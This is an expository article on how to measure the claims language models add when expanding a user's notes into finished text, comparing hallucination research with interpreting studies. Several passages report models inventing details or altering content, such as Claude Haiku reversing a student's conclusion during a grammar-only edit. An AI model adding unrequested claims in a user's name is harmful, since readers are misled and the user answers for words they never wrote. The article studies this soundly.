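# Measuring unrequested content that models add when expanding a user's notes

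## What a model adds when it expands notes

People often give a language model a few short points, or *notes*, and ask it to turn them into a finished text, such as an email, a report or a public notice. *Expansion* refers to both this task and the resulting text. Expansions often contain things the user never supplied, such as a cause, a detail, a promise or an opinion. Measuring this content means comparing the expansion with the notes piece by piece and deciding which pieces the user's request covers.

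Suppose the manager of a block of flats types these notes: "boiler failed Tue night / 14 flats, no hot water / engineer Fri / say sorry / problems: call Dana". The manager asks for a notice to residents, and the model writes:

> We are sorry that the boiler failed on Tuesday night because of a faulty pump. All 14 flats are without hot water. An engineer will come on Friday morning, and we expect hot water back the same day. Portable heaters are available from the office.

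The model added four details that are not in the notes: a faulty pump, a morning time for the engineer's visit (the notes give only Friday), the expectation that hot water will return the same day, and the heaters. It also left out Dana, so a resident with a problem has nobody to call.

Each of the four is an *addition*, a claim in the expansion that the notes do not support, whether or not it is true. The loss of Dana is an *omission*, a point in the notes that the expansion leaves out. A *claim* is a short standalone statement that a reader can check against the notes, and a *supported claim* is one that the notes state or clearly imply. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same unit, because a whole sentence can mix supported and unsupported material, while the smallest possible fragments often lack the context that a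 checker needs. For example, the first sentence of the notice combines the manager's apology and date with a pump that the model added, so it would be wrong to mark the whole sentence as either supported or unsupported. These definitions give two measures, *precision* (the share of the expansion's claims that the notes support) and *recall* (the share of the notes' claims that appear in the expansion). Checking claims by hand is slow, so researchers often use a *judge model*, a language model that decides whether a claim has support.

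The manager would probably not have objected if the notice had also said "We know how inconvenient this is", because notices of this kind usually contain such a line. A *permitted addition* is one that the request, the kind of text or shared knowledge allows. Additions without such a basis are *unrequested additions*, and they include the pump, the morning, the same-day repair and the heaters.

Which additions are acceptable depends on the task, so a judge model's instructions need to specify what the task allows. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, tested judge models on texts from the travel company Expedia. In one task, a model turned structured data about a rental property into a headline and description. It was allowed to choose expressive verbs and adjectives, but every fact had to come from the data. The scoring rules, however, penalised adjectives without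 a basis in the source, so the judges marked down wording that the task allowed. Jing and colleagues recommend adapting the rules to each use.

An *embellishment* is an addition that heightens tone, detail or emphasis beyond the notes, such as "deeply sorry for the severe disruption". In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models revise student essays from 2021, before ChatGPT was released. One of the instructions was to elaborate on existing ideas. A student had written that Google was researching and creating self-driving cars. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash embellished this, writing that the company had been "at the forefront" of the technology, amid a "relentless pursuit" of advancement.

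A *distortion* is a point from the notes whose meaning the expansion changes. "Flat 14 has no hot water" would be a distortion of the boiler notes. Smaller distortions are easier to miss. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) describes an AI editor that changes a reported figure to "exactly 1.5 percent", which adds precision without any new measurement. A strict count of unsupported claims will include distortions, since the notes do not support them either. The separate label is still useful because an editor can delete an addition, such as the heaters, but has to correct a distortion, such as the wrong flat number.

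### Why expanding differs from summarising

Most research on whether generated text stays true to its source developed around tasks such as summarising and translation. A summariser has more material than it needs and can be faithful by selecting from it. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a survey, defines faithfulness according to whether the input contains everything the output needs. If it does, the task is non-open-ended, and faithfulness means consistency with the input. If the input is incomplete, as when a model writes a story from a few keywords, the task is open-ended, and faithfulness means consistency with what is true of the world. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) even says that open-ended generation "requires the model to hallucinate text". *Hallucination* is the field's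 usual word for generated content without a basis in the source or in fact.

The boiler notice doesn't fit neatly into either class. The manager supplied all the content, as someone asking for a translation does, but the notes have 16 words and the notice has 45. Some of the added words come from grammar ("an", "will", "on"), some from convention, such as the wording of the apology, and a few from what the notes imply. The model invented the rest. The notes imply that the engineer is coming about the boiler, and no reader would doubt it. A notice that stated this would be an example of *explicitation*, putting into words what the source only implied.

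How much a model has to invent depends mainly on the length of the text it is asked to write. The following notice contains every point in the notes and adds nothing: "We are sorry that the boiler failed on Tuesday night. All 14 flats are without hot water. An engineer will come on Friday. If you have problems, please call Dana." It has 30 words, almost twice as many as the notes, but the extra words come only from grammar and convention. If a manager asked for a full page from the same notes, the model would have to fill the rest of the page with additions.

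Some research builds that pressure into the task. *LCFO* (2024) defines "summary expansion" as the inverse of summarising and describes a possible writing assistant that turns a person's sketch into a longer draft for the person to revise. In its tests, models expanded a summary, aiming for the length of the original document. *A Benchmark for Text Expansion* (2023) treats expansion as the insertion of modifiers, such as an adjective phrase or a short descriptive clause. It makes some of its example pairs by shortening a sentence and treating the longer original as the correct expansion, so the correct answer contains material that the input lacks. By that standard, "the ageing boiler failed suddenly" is a good expansion of "boiler failed", though it would give a resident two details that the manager never wrote.

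He and colleagues ask for the opposite. In their stricter setting, a model receives an instruction and a list of claims and must write a long text that includes every claim and adds none. One example is a customer-support message about a defective device, written from six claims. They argue that removing every unsupported claim is a well-defined goal, because a checker only has to compare the output with the list. This setting is much closer to what the manager wanted.

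### Support and truth

A claim can be true even if the notes don't support it, as it would be if the engineer opened the boiler on Friday and found a faulty pump. It still wouldn't have been the manager's claim to make, since the manager may not have known the cause, or may have kept quiet about it because of a dispute with the contractor. The sentence about hot water is a forecast, so it can't be checked on the day of the notice, and residents will read it as a promise made in the manager's name.

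Researchers distinguish *faithfulness*, which is consistency with the source, from *factuality*, which is agreement with the world. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) counts a departure from the source as a faithfulness failure "regardless of whether it is factually correct". *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the games took place according to the document and the model answers Paris, the answer is factually correct but unfaithful to the document.

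People also add true details when they write. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, one BBC article covered the choice of a candidate for mayor of London without giving the year of the election. The human-written summary and one model's summary both added "2016", which was correct. The share of additions that are true varies widely between studies. Maynez and colleagues judged over 90% of the material that summarisers added from outside the article to be wrong, whereas Li and colleagues cite work in which more than half of the unsupported names and other entities were factually correct. All these systems date from 2022 or earlier, and current models contain far more factual knowledge.

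Knowledge of public facts helps with notes about an election but hardly at all with notes about an office boiler. Only the user knows the facts behind private notes like these, or they can be found only in the building, and no model has read about them. A fact-checker with an encyclopedia could not tell whether the office has heaters. Anyone other than the user can check such a text only by comparing it with the notes.

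Even a correct guess changes what the writer has to justify. *Same Change, Different Meaning* compares "the effect may persist" with "the effect will persist" and notes that the stronger wording needs more evidence even if it happens to be true. Similarly, the manager could defend the "Friday" in "Friday morning" by citing the booking, but has no evidence for "morning".

### "Intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination

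Researchers call unsupported content an intrinsic or extrinsic hallucination, but they use these terms in incompatible ways. In the older usage, which comes from work on summarising, an intrinsic hallucination misrepresents something in the source and an extrinsic hallucination adds something from outside it. In an example from Jing and colleagues, the source gives the total charge for a booking as 1,078.84 Canadian dollars. A summary that gives 899.50 contains an intrinsic hallucination, while one that gives the correct total and adds that it is about the price of a new iPhone 14 contains an extrinsic one. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) follows this usage.

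Other recent work distinguishes "intrinsic" from "extrinsic" differently. Language models now answer many requests that come with no source document, so Bang et al. define "extrinsic" relative to the model's training data, as does *The Map of Misbelief* (2025). He et al. define it relative to real-world knowledge. "Intrinsic" then covers anything the input does not support, so the faulty pump changes from extrinsic to intrinsic.

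| Source | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | The faulty pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Misrepresents material in the source | Adds material from outside the source | Extrinsic |
| Jing and colleagues | Contradicts the source | Adds facts that the source cannot verify | Extrinsic |
| Bang and colleagues | Contradicts the input or lacks support in it | Is inconsistent with the training data; the input neither supports nor refutes it | Intrinsic, though part of the other definition fits too |
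| He and colleagues | Lacks support in the input | Is inconsistent with real-world knowledge | Intrinsic |

Because of this disagreement over definitions, two reported rates of "intrinsic hallucination" may measure different things. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that comparing performance across these benchmarks "partly compares definitions rather than methods".

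An "addition" is a claim in the expanded text that is not in the notes, whether or not it is true. Unlike "hallucination", the term does not imply a fault, and some additions are exactly what the user wanted. Researchers who study human interpreting already use "addition" and "omission" when they compare what an interpreter said with what the speaker said.

### What the request permits

People who ask for a finished text usually want some help with substance, since they could otherwise have used their notes as they were. When Abdulhai and colleagues gave participants a language model for an essay task, some asked it for ideas and arguments, some wrote one paragraph and had the model finish, and some had it write the whole essay. Maynez and colleagues defend additions even in summaries, provided that they are factual and improve the summary. They note that a good sports report draws on knowledge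 of the game. *Valuable Hallucinations* (2025) argues that unsupported content can be useful because it is speculative, and gives the example of designing a building that does not yet exist.

OpenAI (2025) makes a similar case in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In one example, a user asks for a tweet announcing 40% off all baked goods for Mother's Day. The Model Spec marks a plain one-line announcement as a violation because it "Repeats what the user provided". The approved answer offers three livelier drafts, one of which lists cookies, croissants, cronuts and choux cakes. Developers often train models on *preference pairs*, which are two answers to the same request with one marked better, and this example has the same form. A model trained on many such pairs would learn to treat repeating the notes as a failure.

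But all these cases depend on what the user asked for. An advertisement is supposed to charm, and the approved answer presents its drafts as options and ends with a question to the user. When a user wants existing text translated, reformatted or otherwise transformed, the same Model Spec instead tells the model to change only what the user asked it to change. It also advises leaving out a detail that is both uncertain and inessential, which would have removed the pump. Yet it approves of made-up government statistics when the user requests them for a satirical article. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the character Anthropic intends its Claude models to have, says requests should be read "neither too literally nor too liberally". In its example, a user who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want the content edited.

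But the bakery example is weaker than it looks. If the shop sells no cronuts, the tweet contains invented stock, just as the boiler notice contained invented heaters. In its closing question, the model invites the owner to add something about the brand, and an owner in a hurry could post the draft without noticing the cronuts.

Writers also differ in what they want to keep for themselves. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 109 papers and interviews with 15 writers. Writers who care most about content, such as academics, wanted to own the planning, where the ideas take shape, while those who care most about form, such as novelists and poets, wanted control over the wording and revision. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common each attitude is, but the differences make a single rule for all users look doubtful. The building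 manager is closer to the academics, having settled the content and delegated only the prose. A novelist who typed the same notes for a scene might well want invented details, such as the pump or a feud over who should pay for it.

Models sometimes add content even when the request is narrow. Abdulhai and colleagues also told models to fix only the grammar of the student essays, while showing them an expert's comments on each draft. One student had concluded that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America was not ready for them. Anthropic's Claude Haiku reversed the first claim, writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and removed "perhaps" from the second. It also wrote that the tension the student had predicted would last until production costs came down, a condition that is not in the student's passage.

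## How interpreting research classifies additions and omissions

Interpreters turn speech in one language into speech in another, either while the speaker is still talking (simultaneous interpreting) or after the speaker pauses (consecutive interpreting). Researchers were comparing interpreters' words with speakers' words, piece by piece, decades before language models existed. The classification that later studies use most often comes from Barik (1971), *A Description of Various Types of Omissions, Additions and Errors of Translation*. Barik asked professional interpreters, students and amateurs to interpret taped passages between English and French, then sorted the places where they left material out, added material or said something different from the original. In the abstract of a 1994 reprint, Barik uses "error" only for substitutions "at considerable variance with the original version".

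### Barik's thirteen types

The scheme has four types of omission, four of addition and five of substitution. *Strategies and Errors in Simultaneous Interpreting* (Bozok and Kıncal, 2022) defines all thirteen, and the table below largely follows its definitions. The examples use an invented speech: "The old bridge closed in March. Engineers found cracks in two supports. The council will repair it next year."

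| Type | What the interpreter does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping omission | Leaves out a word or short phrase | "The bridge closed in March." |
| Comprehension omission | Loses a longer stretch through not understanding it | The sentence about cracks is missing |
| Delay omission | Loses a longer stretch while still busy with the previous one | The sentence about cracks is missing |
| Compounding omission | Merges parts of different sentences and loses the rest | "Engineers found cracks in the old bridge." |
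| Qualifier addition | Adds a qualifying word or phrase | "The very old bridge closed in March." |
| Elaboration addition | Adds words or information to explain or give detail | "The old bridge, the one by the station, closed in March." |
| Relationship addition | Adds a connective | "The old bridge closed in March because engineers found cracks." |
| Closure addition | Rounds off a sentence after losing or rephrasing part of it | "Engineers found cracks, and that is the position." |
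| Mild semantic error | Gets a word slightly wrong | "Technicians found cracks." |
| Gross semantic error | Gets a word wrong and changes the meaning | "The council will repair it next month." |
| Mild phrasing change | Rewords the sentence and keeps the gist | "Council repairs will follow next year." |
| Substantial phrasing change | Says something different but keeps part of the gist | "The council has plans for the bridge." |
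| Gross phrasing change | Fails to convey the message | "The council will build a new bridge." |

Comprehension omissions and delay omissions look the same in a transcript and differ only in cause, which the analyst has to infer. *Speech characteristics as progress indicators in simultaneous interpreting by trainee interpreters* (Vančura, 2017) cites Barik's 1975 figures, in which skipping accounts for about 49% of omitted material, delay for 27% and comprehension for 20%.

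Vančura followed nineteen trainees who interpreted from English into Croatian over three months. One of them shortened "his inaugural speech" to "his speech", which is a skipping omission. Another heard "more complex and resplendent" and said the Croatian for "more complex and shinier, more resplendent", an elaboration that adds only a synonym. A third changed "up to 45 seconds" to "even up to 45 minutes". Vančura lists this as a gross semantic error, but the trainee also added "even", which is a qualifier addition.

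A relationship addition can introduce a new claim even when the only new word is a conjunction. A person who joins two true statements with "because" also states that one thing caused the other. This matters a great deal for notes because they usually list points without conjunctions, which a finished text almost always needs.

The boundaries between types are also less firm than they appear in the table. One of Vančura's speakers said that doctors were not keen to prescribe sleeping pills, and that most Japanese people would refuse a product that might make them less alert at work, because their society values constant activity. The trainee dropped that reason and said that doctors were against prescribing the pills and that "therefore" Japanese people did not want to take such products. Vančura calls this a closure addition, which by definition contributes nothing substantial. But "therefore"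 adds a causal link between the doctors' reluctance and the patients' refusal that the speaker never made, so "relationship addition" would fit at least as well.

When interpreters catch a few words and make up the rest of a sentence, Bozok and Kıncal count the result as a gross phrasing change rather than an addition. Vančura does the same, and such inventions made up about 4.5% of all departures in the trainees' first two sessions. They are classified this way because an interpreter who invents is usually covering for something missed, so the invention replaces a real sentence. A detail that a model invents while expanding notes often replaces nothing, so it counts as an addition. A low count of "additions" in an interpreting study therefore doesn't mean that the interpreters invented little.

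### How often interpreters add

Bozok and Kıncal applied the scheme to ten final-year students and four professionals. Each person interpreted one speech from English into Turkish and another from Turkish into English. Both speeches came from TEDx talks about Syrian refugee children, and one bilingual speaker delivered them again so that accent and speed would not affect the comparison. The counts below combine the two directions. The substitution counts are sums of the individual types, because some of the printed totals do not match their parts.

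| | Students, total | Per student | Professionals, total | Per professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1,428 | 143 | 519 | 130 |
| Substitutions and errors | 1,137 | 114 | 411 | 103 |
| Additions | 300 | 30 | 133 | 33 |

Additions are the rarest departure in both groups, making up roughly a tenth of the total for students and an eighth for professionals. The professionals added about as much per person as the students. Four people are too few to establish a difference, but there is no sign here that skilled interpreters add less. The groups differ more in the departures that destroy meaning, with gross phrasing changes averaging 34 per student and 21 per professional.

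Half of the students' additions were elaborations (151 of 300), followed by 74 closure additions, 52 qualifiers and 23 relationship additions. Most of the straightforward additions added emphasis but no specific detail. The qualifiers were mostly intensifiers, such as "very" or the Turkish *çok*, which would count as embellishments in an expansion. Some students also put "about" or "approximately" before figures, which makes the number vaguer and protects an interpreter who isn't sure of it.

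The students made 190 additions when they interpreted into Turkish, their native language, and only 110 when they interpreted into English. Bozok and Kıncal suggest that speaking their own language took less effort and left them time to add things. By contrast, the students made fewer delay omissions into Turkish (175) than into English (385). During the Croatian trainees' course, elaborations that explained something the trainee had just said, rather than adding a synonym, rose from 16% to 27% of all additions. Vančura suggests that better listening may have left more time for extra material. Neither study measured spare capacity directly, but both suggest that interpreters omit when they are struggling and add when they are comfortable. If so, one should expect additions from a system that always produces words easily.

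The students seem not to have noticed many of their additions. In interviews afterwards, they complained about the parts they had missed but generally said they had added nothing significant. A few mentioned approximations. Interpreters know when they have lost a sentence, but adding a "very" feels like normal speech.

### Renditions and non-renditions

Barik's labels work best when one person gives a speech and the interpreter follows along. In a medical appointment, the interpreter may also ask a question, tell someone to wait or answer a question themselves. Cecilia Wadensjö, who studies interpreted conversations, published categories for such exchanges in 1998. She calls an interpreter's version of an utterance a *rendition*. The table's examples imagine a doctor who says "Take one tablet every morning".

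| Category | Relation to the original | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Close rendition | Has the same explicit content, in about the same style | "Take one tablet every morning." |
| Expanded rendition | Has more explicit information | "Take one tablet every morning, with water." |
| Reduced rendition | Has less explicit information | "Take one tablet a day." |
| Summarised rendition | Covers two or more utterances, sometimes by different people | After the doctor and patient discuss the dose: "So it's one tablet a day." |
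| Multi-part rendition | Covers one utterance in pieces, with an interruption between them | "Take one tablet", then, after the patient interrupts, "every morning." |
| Zero rendition | An utterance that the interpreter leaves untranslated | The doctor mutters "Where's my pen?" and the interpreter says nothing |
| Non-rendition | The interpreter says something that translates no earlier utterance | "Could you speak up, please?" |

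None of these labels implies a mistake. The term "zero rendition" covers both leaving the remark about the pen untranslated, which is sensible, and leaving the dose untranslated, which could be dangerous. Wadensjö (2022), in *Interpreting as Interaction*, argues for studying interpreting as a communicative situation as well as a kind of translation. On that view, an interpreter's request that someone speak up is part of the conversation and needs its own explanation.

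For anyone comparing notes with an expansion, the most useful part of this scheme is the question of whether an utterance corresponds to any original. An analyst finds non-renditions by looking for an original behind each of the interpreter's utterances, and zero renditions by looking for a rendition of each original. Measuring precision and recall requires the same two passes, and someone who checks only the expansion's claims will not discover that it omitted a phone contact recorded in the notes.

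The scheme also separates two kinds of addition. In the boiler notice, the sentence about heaters is a non-rendition because it isn't based on any note. "Friday morning" is an expanded rendition of "Fri", so deleting the whole sentence that contains it would also remove the mention of the engineer's visit.

However, "expanded rendition" is too broad a category to determine whether an addition has support. It could cover both an interpreter who spells out something obvious and one who makes up a medical instruction. In the example, "with water" might be either, depending on what the doctor and patient had already discussed. A later proposal partly solves this by separating out "non-close" renditions, whose content differs from the original in substance and not just in explicitness.

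### Additions that interpreters accept

Conference interpreters add things on purpose, and their colleagues often approve. *Variability in the perception of fidelity in simultaneous interpretation* (Gile, 1999) reprints part of a speech that the charity founder Christina Noble gave at UNESCO, and a French interpretation of it. Noble explained that the "Rig" in her foundation's name was meant to encourage oil companies to give something back. The interpreter conveyed this and added that it was a play on words, which French listeners who didn't know the English word "rig" would otherwise have missed. Noble also said "I'm down as the 'Brigade Foundation'", and the interpreter said that this was what was written on the paper. This addition is explicitation, since "down as" already implies a written list or programme.

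Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Interpreting*, draw on interpreting textbooks and research to advise developers of speech translation. They describe several additions that interpreters regard as good practice. At the start of a speech, interpreters may say "hello" or "ladies and gentlemen" even if the speaker did not, so listeners know the interpretation is working. They may briefly explain a place, a public figure or an idiom the audience is unlikely to know. They may also say whose view the speaker is reporting, or admit they did not hear a word clearly.

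A good interpreter may even correct the speaker. If someone says "million" when the context makes it obvious that they meant "billion", the interpreter may say "billion" without comment, because listeners would otherwise blame the interpreter for the mistake. Sperber and colleagues take this reasoning from Roderick Jones, an experienced interpreter and teacher, who wrote that "in order to be faithful to the speaker, the interpreter must betray them". Judging an interpretation by the speaker's intended meaning permits more changes than comparing the wording would. However, an explanation should contain just enough for the particular audience to follow, and should not distract from the speaker's point.

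The greeting is the exception in this list because it conveys nothing the speaker meant. Interpreters tolerate it because it is conventional and doesn't commit the speaker to anything. Much the same reasoning applies when a model opens an email with "I hope you are well".

Explicitation is harder to classify because it falls between supported claims and additions. Gumul opens *Explicitation in simultaneous interpreting* with a blunt definition, "that it is about adding", but immediately calls this imprecise and simplistic. Sometimes the target language requires the interpreter to add something. In Bozok and Kıncal's experiment, one English sentence contained the verb "to leave", whose Turkish equivalents often need an object, and four students supplied one from the context. Bozok and Kıncal counted these as elaboration additions but described them as "necessary". The total number of additions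 therefore depends on whether such cases are included.

Consecutive interpreting looks like the closest human counterpart to expanding notes. The speaker may talk for fifteen minutes or longer, and the interpreter then delivers the speech in the other language from notes and memory. The notes can be sparse, and an interpreter who wrote "cost up" and "project stopped" may well say that the project stopped because costs had risen.

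The status of the "because", however, depends on who adds it. An interpreter heard the speech and can remember that the speaker made the connection, or made it obvious by tone and order, so the notes only had to serve as a reminder. A model that receives the same four words never heard the speech and can only guess that one thing caused the other. The same sentence, written from the same notes, can therefore be a faithful explicitation from an interpreter and an unsupported addition from a model.

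Consecutive interpreters try to be more concise than the speaker because taking turns already lengthens a meeting. Sperber and colleagues cite Jones's rule of thumb that the interpretation should take about 75% as long as the original.

Court interpreters have much less freedom to change what a speaker says. Their codes of conduct commonly forbid them to add, omit, explain or improve anything, because a witness's vagueness or clumsy wording may matter to the case. Silently correcting "million" to "billion" would help a conference audience, but it would change a witness's testimony. Both settings expect accuracy, but a conference audience wants the interpreter to resolve unclear statements, while a court leaves that to lawyers, judges and juries.

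The freedom to add or omit content also varies between expansion requests. A person who supplies notes for a wedding toast gives the model roughly as much freedom as a conference interpreter has. With notes for a witness statement or an accident report, the model should follow the stricter courtroom rule, even though the request may be the same few words, "write this up".

### The dispute over counting

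According to Korpal's *Omission in simultaneous interpreting as a deliberate act* (2012), Barik accepted only omissions of articles, connectives and empty phrases such as "well" and "you see", and treated all others as mistakes. Later researchers objected that interpreters often leave things out because the audience is better off without them.

Korpal tested this with two English speeches full of repetitions, digressions and fillers, which eleven trainees and six professionals interpreted into Polish. Korpal had picked out 19 passages in each speech that an interpreter might reasonably drop. When the speech was slow, the professionals dropped 7 of them on average and the trainees 8. When it was fast, the averages rose to 9 and 10. Both groups agreed that deliberate omission can be acceptable. But when Korpal asked why they had left things out, on a scale from pure overload (1) to pure choice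 (7), their answers averaged just over 4. Interpreters evidently do omit some things on purpose, but they may also say they chose to omit a sentence that they had actually missed.

Gile lists several critics of how Barik identified errors and omissions, including Eliane Bros-Brann, Catherine Stenzl and himself. Bros-Brann's comments appeared in the journal *Babel* in 1975, and John Benjamins' *Henri Barik*, a publisher's list of articles, records a reply from Barik in the same journal the following year. Gile attributes the dispute to linguists and psychologists judging interpreters by norms that interpreters do not share. Being faithful to a speech's purpose may require the interpreter to add information or change a metaphor.

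Jones advises interpreters to leave out some announcements of what a speaker will say next, such as a promise of statistics that follow immediately. He also advises them to add information when colleagues are interpreting from their version into other languages. Scoring an interpretation against the speaker's wording will count these good decisions as errors.

A more basic problem is that people disagree on what counts as an error or omission. Gile gave 96 people the first three minutes of Noble's speech and its French interpretation, and asked them to underline every error or omission. They included professional interpreters, students and translation teachers, and some read the French while others heard it. Their counts ranged from 0 to 33, and both extremes came from professional interpreters reading the same transcript. Fourteen people found at most one error or omission, while thirteen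 found eleven or more.

The counts also did not predict people's overall opinion of the interpretation. Assessors who gave it full marks for fidelity had reported from 0 to 12 errors and omissions. Non-interpreters reported about 8 problems on average when they read the French and about 4 when they heard it. The reading figure is probably the better guide for written expansions, because readers can reread them.

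Gile's assessors had no definition of an error or omission to work from, so the experiment does not show that careful definitions would fail. Gile expected explicit criteria and instructions to reduce the disagreement, and warned against relying on one or two assessors until someone had tested such methods. In 1976 the psychologist David Gerver, quoted by Vančura, had already called the criteria in both Barik's method and his own "purely subjective".

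The critics are more convincing about omissions than about additions. An interpreter who drops a repetition can argue that the audience lost nothing, but adding a claim attributes to the speaker something they didn't say, so it needs a specific justification, such as a pun that would otherwise fail or a verb that requires an object. None of the critics' arguments justifies adding a detail that the speaker neither said nor meant. Their defence of omission is also weaker for notes than for speeches, because people who write notes have usually already removed repetitions and fillers, so a missing point is more likely to have mattered.

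Researchers have since tried to count departures without treating them all alike. Vančura sorted the trainees' omissions by their effect, using the interpreting researcher Alessandra Riccardi's categories of strategic, negligible and disturbing departures. Over the course, strategic omissions rose from 14% to 40% of the total and disturbing ones fell from 21% to 13%, an improvement that a plain count would not have shown. In *Quality in simultaneous interpreting with text*, a study of English–Chinese interpreting at a United Nations conference, Zhao and Pöchhacker (2025) grade departures as minor, major or critical.

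The question has become more pressing now that researchers compare interpreters with machines. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) describes a study of English–Greek interpreting in which a human interpreter made 49 errors and an AI system made 28. But most of the human's errors were omissions, and the rates of major errors were close, at 1.9 per 1,000 words for the human and 1.4 for the AI system. The human's major errors mainly lost information, whereas the AI system's affected references to institutions and the speaker's stance. Another recent comparison, of interpreting between English and Polish, still used unweighted counts based on Barik's scheme.

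Ding's own study compared five commercial systems with 26 human interpreters working from English into Chinese. Two experienced interpreters weighted each error in meaning by whether a listener would still get the main message. The best system scored in the upper part of the human range on a prepared speech by Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister. No system came close to the stronger human groups on an unscripted interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The humans tended to select and condense, while even the best systems were more likely to distort the meaning or lose track of the conversation. Such distortions are hard for an audience to detect because the sentences still sound fluent and nothing seems to be missing.

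### Where the analogy breaks down

Simultaneous interpreters typically speak two to five seconds behind the speaker, and must listen, remember and talk at the same time. Several of Barik's types result from this time pressure. An interpreter makes a delay omission because the speaker has already begun the next sentence, and a closure addition often completes a sentence that the interpreter started before knowing how it would end. A model that expands notes has all of them from the start, so it cannot omit one because the speaker went too fast, and an annotator labeling an omission would have no basis for choosing between "comprehension" and "delay".

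An interpreter's source is also more complete than a set of notes. The speaker uses whole sentences, with connectives, tone of voice and often slides or gestures. The rest of the speech may clarify an ambiguous word, and in some settings the interpreter can ask the speaker. The writer of notes has left out whatever seemed obvious at the time. A model can ask the writer too, but if it doesn't, it has to leave gaps in the text or fill them without evidence.

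In Bozok and Kıncal's experiment, omissions outnumbered additions by almost five to one among students and about four to one among professionals. The participants were trying to keep up with more material than they could handle. Notes as short as the building manager's contain very little to omit, so additions could easily outnumber omissions when a model expands them.

Recipients also differ in how easily they can catch and remove additions. Conference delegates who need an interpreter usually can't check the interpretation against the original, and once they hear an addition, it is too late to remove it. A person who asks a model to expand their notes has the source, understands it better than anyone and can read the draft before sending it.

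## Choosing test notes and labelling additions by hand

Counting additions requires choosing the notes, wording the request and deciding how to label the claims in the expansion. Each choice can change the count a great deal, so a reported rate means little without a description of all three.

### Where the notes come from

Real notes are the obvious choice for a test set, but they are awkward to work with. *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice* (Kupferschmidt, O'Doherty and Skorburg, 2025) reports interviews with 20 clinicians at a children's rehabilitation centre in Ontario. Ten of them had tried two AI tools for three weeks each. Both tools turned a therapist's scratch notes into a formal clinical record. Some therapists wrote their notes in full sentences, some used shorthand or symbols, and some relied on memory. A test set of neat bullet points would miss most of that variety.

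The person who wrote real notes can also explain them. One therapist complained that when notes said a child "was anxious", the software would change this to "has anxiety". An outsider might accept that as a paraphrase, but the therapist knew that a therapist in that position could not say it.

People change their notes when they know a model will read them. Several therapists wrote a second, fuller set just for the tool, and some submitted an almost finished record, partly because they feared the model would invent things if the notes were sparse. Testing on those fuller notes would make the model look more faithful than it would be with the originals. It is better to collect notes that people wrote for their own use, and to ask them what they meant before they see the expansion, because after reading a fluent draft they may believe they meant what is in it.

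If the author of the notes is unavailable, a second model can stand in. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) describes a writing test in which only a simulated user knows the missing names, numbers and facts, and the writing model has to ask for them. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but a simulated author knows only what the experimenter wrote down, whereas a real manager might reply that heaters had never come up.

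Researchers more often work backwards from a finished text. *HoWToBench* (2026), a benchmark of writing ability, uses a model to reduce a human-written text to a summary and a theme of at most five words, then includes both in the writing request. In *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026) had no notes from before the peer reviews were written, so they had a model copy three to five criticisms word for word from each finished review. This method can produce thousands of examples, each with a human text for comparison.

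However, compressed texts are tidier than real notes. Their author had already worked out the order and the connections, and a summary has no private abbreviations. The finished text also contains material that the compressed notes lack, so a score based on similarity to it rewards a model for guessing. The Ontario centre faced a related problem when it built one of its two tools. It had thousands of finished records, but paired them with synthetic scratch notes for training. Therapists later complained of missing recommendations and material under the wrong headings. One had seen recommendations disappear with both tools, though, so the synthetic notes can't be the whole explanation.

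A third approach is to write notes with a deliberate gap. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave models three-part questions with reference material that covered one, two or all three parts. The incomplete material was meant to contain an "inference trap", a tempting conclusion about the missing part. One example said that visitors to Britain pay a health surcharge and that their families have the same entitlement, but not what the payment covers. The trap was to conclude that healthcare is then free for the whole family. The boiler notes contain a similar trap, because they mention an engineer's visit but not when the hot water will return.

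An experimenter who plants gaps in the notes knows in advance where to look for invented details. But the rate of invention depends on how strongly the gaps prompt a model to fill them. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled 40% of the gaps in Mohammadi's scenario about family rights and 97% in the one about automating job applications, so neither figure predicts the rate for ordinary notes.

Missing information doesn't always lead to invention. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) removed or blurred details in requests to research agents, which are AI systems that search for sources and write reports. The answers covered less of what the user wanted, but their cited claims showed no sign of more hallucination. Those agents could look up missing facts, but the time of the boiler engineer's visit can't be found by searching.

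Estimating how much a model adds for actual users requires real notes. Planted gaps are more useful for comparing two models or two requests, and compressed texts are more useful for tests that need many examples.

### Wording the request

The same notes should go to the model with at least three different requests. The first is just "write this up as a notice to residents", which is probably close to what most people type. The second adds "use only what is in the notes", and the third instead adds "include any details that would help".

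In Mohammadi's results, when the request did not mention new content, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the missing parts, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the material and to say when it did not cover something reduced the rates to 0% and 6%. Both models are small, but they could evidently avoid most unsupported claims when told to, so the 71% and 90% rates describe their default behaviour, not their ability.

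The extra sentence led Llama to leave unanswered 7% of the parts that the material did cover. Both models also still overstated the material. For example, "many job sites prohibit bots" became a flat "no". The instruction let the models write that the material did not cover a point instead of guessing. A notice to residents has no natural place for such a remark, so the model would have to leave the gap unmentioned or raise it with the manager separately. The result may therefore not fully apply to expansions.

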